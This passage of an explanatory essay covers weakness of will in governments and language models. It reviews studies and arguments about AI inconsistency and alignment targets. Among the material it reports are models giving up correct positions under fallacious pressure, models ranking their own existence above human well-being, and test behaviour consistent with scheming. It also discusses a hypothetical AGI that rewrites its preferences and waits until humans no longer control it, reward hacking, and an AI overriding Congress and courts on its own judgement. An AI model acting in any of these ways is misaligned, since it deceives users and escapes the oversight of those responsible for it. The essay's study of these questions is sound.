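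This reply shows that there is one agent, but a single agent can change its mind without being weak. Elections exist partly to let voters change their country's policy. The repeated reversals are better evidence of weakness than any single reversal. Hernandez Flowerman points out that emissions rules have little effect if they last only a few years. A country that keeps switching pays for new rules and then loses most of their benefit. The traveller with cyclic preferences similarly pays for each swap and ends up with her original ticket. Both parties have reason to regret this loss, whichever policy they prefer.

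Many social scientists would explain inaction on climate as a collective-action problem. Suppose each of two countries can pay 3 to cut its emissions, and each cut is worth 2 to each country. If both cut, each gains 1. But whatever the other country does, each is better off by 1 if it doesn't cut, so neither does. In this model, the US does what is best for itself and isn't weak-willed. The problem comes from how the countries' incentives interact.

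Hernandez Flowerman answers that such models are too idealised to explain real failures. Countries care about more than economic output, their citizens disagree, and governments act through a political process that doesn't simply carry out what citizens want. This shows that the models are incomplete, but they can still identify part of the cause. According to CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement*, the talks collapsed mainly because countries disagreed about phasing out fossil fuels. The US didn't attend, so its weakness of will can't be the whole explanation.

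A better reply would be that American policy reversed in 2017, 2021 and 2025, although the costs and benefits of cutting emissions did not. If those payoffs explained the policy, it should have changed only when they did. Her explanation of polarisation is also strategic, since it depends on parties that gain from delay. The models seem most useful for describing how parties behave inside the government, and used that way they support her account.

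She largely accepts the objection that veto points are deliberate safeguards, and thinks it may be good that such a powerful agent can't easily act rashly. But she has reservations, because veto points also preserve injustice and leave citizens exposed to crises.

The Paris record suggests a stronger criticism of veto points. A safeguard against rashness should slow leaving an agreement as well as joining one. Veto points made it hard to pass a lasting climate law, which encouraged presidents to act alone. The next president could then undo their decisions alone. The Senate approved the UNFCCC unanimously, but this did not give it a say over leaving the treaty.

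Hernandez Flowerman hopes that identifying the break will help people choose a remedy. An agent prone to true akrasia, for example, might abolish the filibuster. But that would let one narrow majority pass a climate law and the next repeal it, so a remedy for blocked judgements could make it harder to follow through on them.

### Congress as a "they"

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle raises a different doubt about treating a legislature as an agent. In *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992), he argues that "legislative intent" is a contradiction in terms. Individual members have intentions, but those who vote for the same bill may want different things from it, and the result may also depend on the order of the votes.

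Suppose three legislators are choosing between a strong climate bill, a weak one and no bill. Their majority preferences form a cycle, because most prefer the strong bill to the weak one, most prefer the weak bill to no bill, and most prefer no bill to the strong one. If they vote first between the two bills and then between the winner and no bill, they end up with no bill. If they start with the weak bill against no bill, the strong bill wins, and if they start with no bill against the strong bill, the weak bill wins. Whoever chooses the order of the votes can get any of the three results, so the outcome is poor evidence of what the legislature as a whole wanted.

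Shepsle's argument is less damaging to group agency than it may seem, because on Pettit's account a group needs a procedure and some consistency over time, but its members need not share the intention behind each decision. Congress can enact a public text that binds officials even if no single purpose lies behind it. An assistant can ask a person what she meant by an unclear instruction, but if Shepsle is right, nobody can ask Congress what it meant by an unclear statute. A system applying such a statute would have to rely on rules of interpretation, like those that courts use, and different rules may give different answers.

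### Reversals that need no election

A government can also break a promise while the same people hold office and want the same things. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed how in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces it will not build dams there. But people know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be the best policy, so they build, and the government builds the dams.

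Kydland and Prescott call such a policy time-inconsistent because it is the best plan beforehand but no longer the best choice when it is time to carry it out. Alice's preferences reverse because of how she discounts the future, but a government can face this problem even if its preferences never change, because people act on what they expect it to do.

Their best-known application is to inflation, which a simplified example with illustrative numbers can show. Unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation is what people expected, and each point of unexpected inflation reduces it by one point, because firms hire more when prices rise faster than agreed wages. The government would like no inflation and 3 per cent unemployment. It measures harm as

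harm = (inflation)² + (unemployment − 3)²

| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (promise kept) | 5 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 (promise broken) | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The government promises zero inflation. If people believe it, its best choice is to create 1 per cent inflation, which halves the harm. But people anticipate this. If they expect 1 per cent, its best choice is 1.5 per cent, and expectations keep rising until they reach 2 per cent, where the government no longer gains by exceeding them. Unemployment is then back at 5 per cent, and the harm is twice what it would have been if the government could have bound itself to its promise.

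One commitment device is to hand the decision to an independent central bank. The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In this example, a banker who gives inflation four times as much weight as the government does would choose an inflation rate of 0.5 per cent. By the government's own measure, the harm would be 4.25, almost as low as if it had kept its promise. Unlike the smokers in Mindanao, who put money at risk to strengthen their resolve, this government gives the decision to someone with different preferences.

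The arrangement weakens democratic control. Interest rates affect who has a job and who can afford a mortgage, but voters cannot dismiss the person who sets them. A banker who cares unusually strongly about inflation will also do less than the public would like when a recession throws people out of work. In the United States, Congress limits this problem by setting the Federal Reserve's goals in law. Congress could also change that law, so the commitment depends on legislators leaving it alone.

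In another 1992 article, Shepsle described a similar trade-off for agencies in general. If legislators keep an agency under close political control, its officials can't easily pursue their own policies, but the next majority can redirect them. If legislators insulate the agency, it is harder for later majorities to change the policy but easier for the officials to do so. This problem would be severe for an independent climate agency. A central bank works mainly through interest rates, while cutting emissions involves taxes, public spending and land use, so elected politicians would have to give up much more power to put these beyond their successors' reach.

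### Whom an aligned system would serve

Suppose the EPA had used an AI system to pay out the clean energy grants and told it to align with the US government. When Zeldin froze the money, the system would have needed a definition of "the government".

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals whatever the effects on others, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's broader goals and considers everyone it affects. They use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and acknowledge that these could be different parties. In a government they usually are, since a contractor may build the system, an agency runs it, the White House directs the agency, and Congress pays for the system.

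If the operator is the agency, direct alignment means following the agency's current orders, so the system stops the payments. This has some democratic justification, because voters elected the president who chose Zeldin. But if the full appeals court is right, the system would have helped an official break the law.

Aligning the system with statutes would avoid this where the law is clear, but in this case judges gave three successive answers. The system could have kept the money in the account until the courts finished, which at least would have been reversible. But delay favors the official who wants to stop the payments, since he gets most of what he wants for as long as the case lasts.

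The Constitution's stated aims are too general to decide the matter, because supporters and opponents of the grants can both claim to promote the general welfare. Its procedures are more useful. Congress authorises spending, the executive carries it out, and courts settle disputes between them.

The remaining target is citizens' interests, which is closer to social alignment. Korinek and Balwit begin with an ideal in which society ranks every option and the system follows that ranking. A perfectly altruistic operator could also achieve this in theory. But they warn that an altruist who misjudged society's preferences would become a dictator, particularly if no democratic process could correct the mistake. An AI system that paid the grants because it thought Americans needed clean energy, whatever Congress, the president and the courts said, would run this risk.

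Arrow's theorem is another reason to think the ideal unattainable. Social alignment therefore relies on a partial ordering, which contains only the rankings that people generally agree on. A system is socially aligned if it never contradicts those rankings. Nearly everyone would rather see the $20 billion go to honest lenders or back to the Treasury than to fraudsters, but people disagree about whether to lend it or return it. A socially aligned system would therefore check recipients for fraud, but the partial ordering doesn't determine whether it should pay the honest ones.

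Korinek and Balwit would also count rankings with near-universal support, which gives a system more guidance. Lowering the standard much further would allow cycles again. With three options, as in the climate vote, simple majorities can form a cycle, but they cannot if each ranking needs the support of more than two-thirds. Where society remains divided, Korinek and Balwit think it may still agree to let operators choose, and otherwise they see settling the conflict as a task for governance. That is reasonable, but it gives a divided government no new way to settle its own divisions.

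The answer also depends on which society counts. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, and the failure of nearly 200 countries to reach agreement at COP31 fits this. A system could respect everything Americans agree on and still ignore the Marshall Islands, whose environment minister said at the conference that his country looks to the US for leadership. The aims of a smaller group, such as a state, can also conflict with those of the country. New York passed a law in 2024 to charge fossil fuel companies $75 billion over 25 years for climate damage, and Mother Jones reports that a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the state could not enforce it. A billing system that faithfully served New York would have had to stop because of the federal ruling.

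When a payment is disputed, the most defensible choice is probably to align an AI system with the procedure for settling the dispute. The system would follow current orders within the limits of statutes as courts interpret them, and would report conflicts to people with the authority to resolve them. Korinek and Balwit favour imposing some norms directly on AI systems as well as on their operators. A rule against moving money in defiance of a court order would be a good candidate.

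Human officials generally carry out each new administration's orders, but slowly. Those who think an order is illegal can object, ask for it in writing or resign, and their resistance gives courts and legislators time to respond. An AI system that carried out the same orders within minutes would serve its operator better than they do, and would make the next policy reversal easier.

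## Language models that act against their stated judgement

Like the principal, the AI system can be inconsistent. Suppose an agency uses a language model to pay out grants. A language model is a program that writes text by choosing one likely word after another, usually with some randomness, so the same application can get different answers on different days.

A system is aligned only if it serves its principal reliably, and this one could be unreliable in several ways. It might vary by chance, approving an honest lender on Monday and rejecting the same lender on Tuesday. Officials could deal with this by running the system several times and taking the most common answer. The system might also state that it should check every applicant for fraud, and then pay without checking. If its stated principles don't guide what it does, officials can't learn how it will behave by asking it. Or it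 might check properly until an applicant complains about the delay, and then always give in. Applicants could then make it serve them instead of the agency by complaining.

Asking whether the model is aligned with itself doesn't distinguish these cases. If the target is whatever the model's own procedure produces, the model always meets it, as the teacher on her couch does.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

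Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error comes from chance. They usually put each question to a model at least 30 times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and close to 1 if almost all of its error comes from differences between its answers.

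Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly, and an answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The first always fails on the same tenth of the questions, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0. The second has a 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly. On each question its bias² is 0.1², or 0.01, and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. Taking the most common of many answers to each question would correct nearly all of the second model's mistakes but none of the first's.

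The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Variance still made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

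Larger models did not consistently do better on this measure. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors overall, so a rising share of variance means that consistent mistakes decreased faster than random ones, not that the models became more erratic.

Averaging twice as many answers roughly halved the variance, as statistical theory predicts. Averaging suits science questions better than payments, because an agent often can't undo its actions.

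Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because most of their tasks have a known right answer and they believe nothing in these tasks rewarded the wrong behaviour. They worry that where training does reward the wrong behaviour, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve.

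Their method would also miss the payment system that gives in to complaints, unless someone complained during the test. *SPINE* (2026) applies that kind of pressure by having a second program play a user who disputes the model's position for up to 25 turns. On each turn, the program chooses from 23 kinds of fallacious argument and one legitimate kind. The researchers tested DeepSeek V4 Pro at four settings of "temperature", which controls how much chance affects its choice of words. At every setting, the model had abandoned its position by the last turn in 91 to 93 per cent of cases. Very little of this is due to chance, so running the model again and counting answers wouldn't help.

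### Knowing the rule and breaking it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for a gap between what a model works out and what it does. In each of 50 rounds, the model presses one of several buttons, which pay different amounts on average. It has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better. A standard rule is to score each button by its average payoff so far plus a bonus, which is larger for buttons pressed less often, and then press the button with the highest score.

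In 64 games, the researchers had Google's Gemma 2 27B write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. When the calculation was correct, the model pressed that button in only 21 per cent of cases, and in 58 per cent it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives the second figure as 64 per cent).

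A much smaller version of Gemma 2 failed differently. When the record of the game showed one button pressed many times, it chose that button 96 per cent of the time, however low its reward was. The large model did so 14 per cent of the time. The small model's failure resembles smoking as the habit theory describes it, with a cue triggering the behaviour directly, while the large model's is closer to that of a person who chooses the donuts in front of them. Both models are old and fairly small by 2026 standards, and Schmied and colleagues did not test leading ones.

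Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, uses the word akrasia for failures of this kind and offers a preliminary "Akrasia Benchmark" to measure them. It has 132 questions with known answers, such as the capital of France, simple sums and common misconceptions. The model gets each question in four conditions:

- baseline, a plain version of the question;
- synonym, the same question in different words;
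- temporal, the question again after about 250 tokens (short pieces of text) of filler;
- temptation, the question with pressure towards a wrong answer, such as "Many people say it's London", a wrong multiple-choice option, or "It's not Paris, is it?"

Yang counts only questions that the model answers correctly in the baseline condition. A slip is a wrong answer to one of these in any other condition. The synonym and temporal conditions show how often the model would slip without temptation. The table gives the proportion of answers that stayed correct, with ranges across four ways of generating the answers.

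| Model | Synonym | Temporal | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83–0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94–0.96 |

The results also suggest that Llama's slips are not random. At its most random setting, Llama slipped 17 per cent of the time under temptation. Yang then generated five answers to each question at that setting and kept the one most consistent with the baseline. If the slips were independent, all five answers would be wrong about once in 7,000 questions. The kept answer was wrong 12 per cent of the time, so temptation must cause repeated slips on the same questions.

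Yang calls the method "way too simplistic" and acknowledges that the questions are too easy. The name is also a problem, because a model that switches from Paris to London under pressure has changed its answer to a factual question but hasn't acted against a judgement about what to do. It is more like Neil Levy's smoker, who changes her mind when a cigarette is available.

Yang also asked 11 models whether "scheming", or pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else, is the best course of action, all things considered. All 11 rejected it, yet several had behaved in ways consistent with scheming in tests by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. Yang sees this behaviour as a lapse of self-control rather than evidence of a hidden plan.

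A model that condemns scheming in general and then schemes may not be acting against its judgement of that particular act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Julie, who knowingly chooses the more expensive of two options, perhaps a week in Paris instead of a week in Peoria. She isn't weak-willed, because cost is only one consideration and she thinks Paris is better overall. A model with a goal to achieve might likewise treat its objection to scheming as one consideration among several. To show akrasia, a researcher would need the model's judgement about that act at that moment, which is closer to what Schmied and colleagues recorded.

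*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) is about choices between rewards rather than about facts. When offered one candy now or three later, all 13 models chose to wait. The researchers then told the models that they were under pressure and didn't want to wait, and all 13 took the single candy. In a similar pilot with other delayed rewards, all 55 choices that changed went from the later reward to the immediate one. One model at first chose the later reward on all 27 questions, explaining that an AI has no immediate financial need. After the prompt about pressure, it chose the immediate reward on 21 of them.

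The reversals are striking, but the models may just have been following instructions, because the prompt specified their preferences, whereas Alice became impatient at the donut shop without being told that she was.

### How coherent models' preferences are

Other researchers have found that models do have some stable preferences, although these experiments might suggest they have none. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked about pairs repeatedly and in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

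They then tried to find numbers that would reproduce each model's choices. Their method gives outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ converts the gap between the two averages into a probability. If the gap is 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The better such numbers fit the choices, the more coherent the preferences are.

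Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences. They also counted cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which are the kind of preferences that made the traveller with her tickets a money pump. A model that chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Some models ranked their own existence above human well-being, so coherent preferences do not guarantee alignment.

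The absence of cycles in a model's preferences doesn't prove that the model has values. A program that always chose whichever outcome came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle. Researchers therefore need to know whether the model's rankings affect anything else it does.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles. For questions from Quora and similar ones, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Excluding models that strongly favoured one position on the screen changed the correlation to −0.60. For professional tasks, it was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from no relation.

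Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, since preferences that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. That description is fair, but the cause matters to anyone using the model. Asking again with the order reversed can cancel out a bias towards the first option, but it won't resolve a conflict between two things the model favours.

Their results contain a possible conflict of that kind. The models favoured questions they could answer very helpfully, but avoided those where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, the second effect is large enough for a model to choose the question without the unwelcome answer about 86 per cent of the time. A question from a user who needs to hear that her business plan is hopeless has both features. In ordinary use the model can't swap her question for another, but it might answer less directly.

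Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for what they prefer. They first repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with seven models and found coherent rankings, which predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices they had held back for testing. They then gave the models competitive writing tasks and told each one that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. The outcome was sometimes high and sometimes low in that model's own ranking. A panel of other models compared the texts without being shown which outcome each was written for.

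| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Outcome ranked high, against outcome ranked low | 51.2% |
| Prompt urging effort, against no urging | 76.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models' own rankings made no detectable difference to how well they wrote. The method easily detected other influences, since the models wrote better when the prompt urged them to and worse when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence of a motive. They cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did their tasks. The rankings seem to predict some choices without acting as incentives.

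Inconsistency can also affect what a model infers about its principal. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for numerical estimates of a person's preferences. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. They found that no single set of values could faithfully reproduce the models' estimates. An assistant that relied on these estimates could treat a consistent person as though she contradicted herself.

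### Whether a model has a better judgement

Akrasia is acting against one's own judgement, so a model can be akratic only if it can make judgements. On Philip Pettit's account, the workers' company can be akratic even though it has no feelings or brain. Gemma 2 seems to qualify in the same way, because within a single response it states a rule, correctly calculates which button the rule favours, and presses another.

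What the model writes also affects what it does. In games with ten buttons, the larger Gemma 2 models tried about 65 per cent of the buttons when they reasoned in writing first, but only 25 per cent when they didn't. So the model's written conclusions normally influence its choice but don't determine it in these cases, which is much of what people mean when they say that someone knew better.

The opposing explanation is that the model has learned two separate skills. It can write out the formula because many textbooks contain it, and it can plausibly continue a record of button presses, but training has connected these skills only loosely. In one remedy, the researchers arranged for every button to be pressed once at the start, and the largest model then played almost as well as the standard rule. This result fits the explanation because the remedy looks more like supplying missing information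 than strengthening a weak will.

Models' reports of temptation don't settle whether they are tempted. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, models said they were tempted in 6 of 14 answers about an impossible task, and in 6 of 8 when asked to assume human impulses. The samples are small, but they suggest that models describe temptation partly because they are prompted to. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed for the smoker, what an agent says about its values is also behaviour that needs explaining.

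Pettit's account also suggests that the word fits best within a single conversation, where the model can still see its earlier answer and the user may be relying on it. A model that promises to check for fraud and then doesn't, in the same conversation, is more like the political party that breaks a promise. A model that answers the same question differently in two separate conversations is like the public in an opinion poll, which never committed to being consistent. It normally can't see in one conversation what it wrote in the other.

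A designer who thinks a model acts against its own judgement will want to make it follow that judgement more reliably. That is an improvement only if the judgement is good. Huck Finn thought he should turn Jim in, and his failure to do so saved Jim. Similarly, a model that had concluded it should deceive its users would be safer if it usually failed to act on that conclusion.

### Whether inconsistency will fade

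Some alignment researchers expect capable agents to become coherent. If several parts of an agent work towards one goal while the others obstruct each other, the cooperating parts will achieve more and may gradually win over or suppress the rest. A motive that leads the agent to plan ahead has a further advantage. A smoker's wish to quit can lead her to throw out her cigarettes and sign a contract to quit, whereas her craving doesn't lead her to plan ways of weakening that wish.

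But people smoke for decades despite this. Friends and advertisements keep renewing the craving, and longer-term motives can support it, such as a smoker's wish to remain someone who enjoys a cigarette with friends. The argument shows only that coherent parts have an advantage, which may not be decisive.

Other researchers think that strong coherence, meaning the pursuit of one fixed goal in every situation, is unnatural for anything that learns. Training strengthens whatever worked in a particular kind of situation, so an agent acquires many tendencies whose strength varies with the situation, and no fixed weighting of them would describe it. Such an agent also would not choose to become strongly coherent, because by its present values it would lose most of what it cares about, just as few people would take a pill that left them with a single goal.

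They might take other pills, though. The smoker would presumably take one that removed her craving, which would make her slightly more coherent. Many such choices could make an agent much more coherent without its ever choosing coherence itself. The agent might also stop well short of full coherence, once it had removed the desires it rejected and kept several that it valued.

Measurements so far don't settle whether more capable models are more consistent. Mazeika et al. and Wang et al. found that more capable models make more coherent choices between pairs of options. Hägele et al. found that larger models' errors on hard tasks aren't reliably more consistent. These results are compatible, because a short choice leaves little room for the variation that accumulates over a long task.

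Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to one group seemed less coherent to the other. This is weak evidence about the agents themselves, because an ant may look more coherent than a person just because it does fewer things.

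*Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that inconsistency could be a stage in training, and that weak-willed AIs could come before any single-minded ones. In the essay's account, a system might first learn reflexes that work well enough, and only later learn to plan. Its planning would at first be worse than its reflexes at most things, so it would learn to rely on the reflexes, and might still do so in some situations after its planning had become better.

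The small Gemma 2 model behaved roughly this way. After Schmied and colleagues trained it further by rewarding good results in the button game, it became less likely to copy the most frequent choice. The rate of copying fell from 70 to 35 per cent when the record contained only a few repetitions, but the tendency remained strong when there were many.

An AI might also remove its own inconsistencies. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes a highly capable AI that discounts the future hyperbolically, as Alice does. On Tuesday it will have a choice between 16 units of some resource immediately and 30 units on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so it wants to wait. On Tuesday it will value them at 16 and 30/2 = 15, so it will take the 16.

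If the AI can rewrite its own preferences, it can prevent this reversal. On Monday, it changes the weight on a reward *t* days away from 1/(1 + *t*) to 1/(1 + *t* + *m*), where *m* is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday *m* is 1, so the rewards are still worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, and the AI waits. Its later selves will discount rewards as its Monday self wanted. If it had made the same change on Tuesday instead, it would also have become consistent, but it would have fixed the preference for taking the 16.

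Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why the AI might not rewrite its preferences, at least at first. For example, its designers may have prevented it from doing so, or it may dislike the change itself. It may wait until humans no longer control it, to avoid alerting them, or it may consider even a brief delay in gathering resources too great a loss. Relativity makes elapsed time depend on motion and gravity, so "days since the change" may not have a single meaning for an AI that travels widely.

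The AI might also bind its later self, for example by reducing that self's intelligence or information, so that it follows the old plan because it can't trust itself to make a better one. This would worry the AI's users, who would then depend on a system that had deliberately made itself less capable. Miller and Yampolskiy advise designers who can choose an AI's preferences to choose consistent ones.

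However, inconsistency may be useful. *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* notes that an agent can judge its success only by internal signs, so it could reward hack by improving those signs without changing the world. In the post's example, a woman wants to be successful and judges her success by how successful she feels. Rejection would make her feel less successful, so she plans to apply only to an undemanding university that is sure to accept her. But she also wants a friend to think she is successful, and she feels guilty about avoiding the better university. The guilt makes her apply there, and her two conflicting goals bring her closer to real success than either measure of her success would have alone.

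One commenter objects that people often cheat themselves this way, and that those who don't refrain because they care about the real thing. The post's author agrees that such cheating is common, and wants to explain why people don't carry it to the point of death. No formal model or experiment supports the conjecture yet.

The benefit credited to inconsistency may instead come from having more than one measure. The woman could give fixed weights to her own sense of success and her friend's opinion, and the resulting consistent ranking could still lead her to apply. A second measure would not help if it had the same flaw as the first, for example if her friend was impressed by any acceptance letter. This is a reason to check an AI system's success in several independent ways, but not to leave it with conflicting goals.

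### Endorsement and trained assent

A model could be perfectly consistent and still only recite the values its developer gave it. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine the values in the document and come to endorse them as its own, partly because the company thinks values imposed from outside are likely to be brittle. Anthropic also acknowledges that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement, so it doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the values are right.

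This caution is justified, because a model trained to approve of its values will say that it approves of them whether or not it does in any deeper sense. The same problem arose with the successfully brainwashed Huck. But a value isn't disqualified just because training produced it. People get many of their values from parents and teachers, and can still endorse them.

If a value affects what a model does when nobody is asking about it, that may be a sign that the model endorses the value. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models wrote worse texts when success would fund something harmful. The researchers chose harms that developers had probably trained models to oppose. The models' own rankings of other outcomes had no such effect. Trained aversions therefore seem to guide behaviour better than the rankings do, so a trained aversion isn't necessarily superficial.

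Influence on behaviour is not enough, though, since Frankfurt's unwilling addict acts on a desire he rejects. It is also not enough for a value to carry over to new situations, since training can produce that too. Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to situations the training had not covered.

How a model responds to argument would be better evidence of whether it endorses its values on reflection. Someone who does should keep a value when given a bad argument against it and reconsider it when given a good one. *SPINE* includes a legitimate form of argument as well as fallacies, so researchers could compare how a model responds to each. A model that gives up its values equally often in both cases is responding to pressure, and one that never gives them up may only be repeating them.

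Developers could also train two copies of a model on opposing values and ask each to examine the values it had learned. If both approved with equal confidence, their approval would show little beyond the effect of training. If only the copy with the worse values found fault with its own, the other copy's approval would count for more. The developers would still have to decide which values were worse, and both copies would have learned much of their moral reasoning from the same human texts.

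A further test could offer a model a commitment like the ones smokers in Mindanao signed. Before a long conversation, researchers could let the model record a commitment that it could later withdraw only by citing new evidence, and see whether it chose to do so. If it used the option to protect only the values it professes, it would be doing something like what the smokers did. Its developer could also have trained it to do that, so the test would be most informative with a model that had never seen such an offer.
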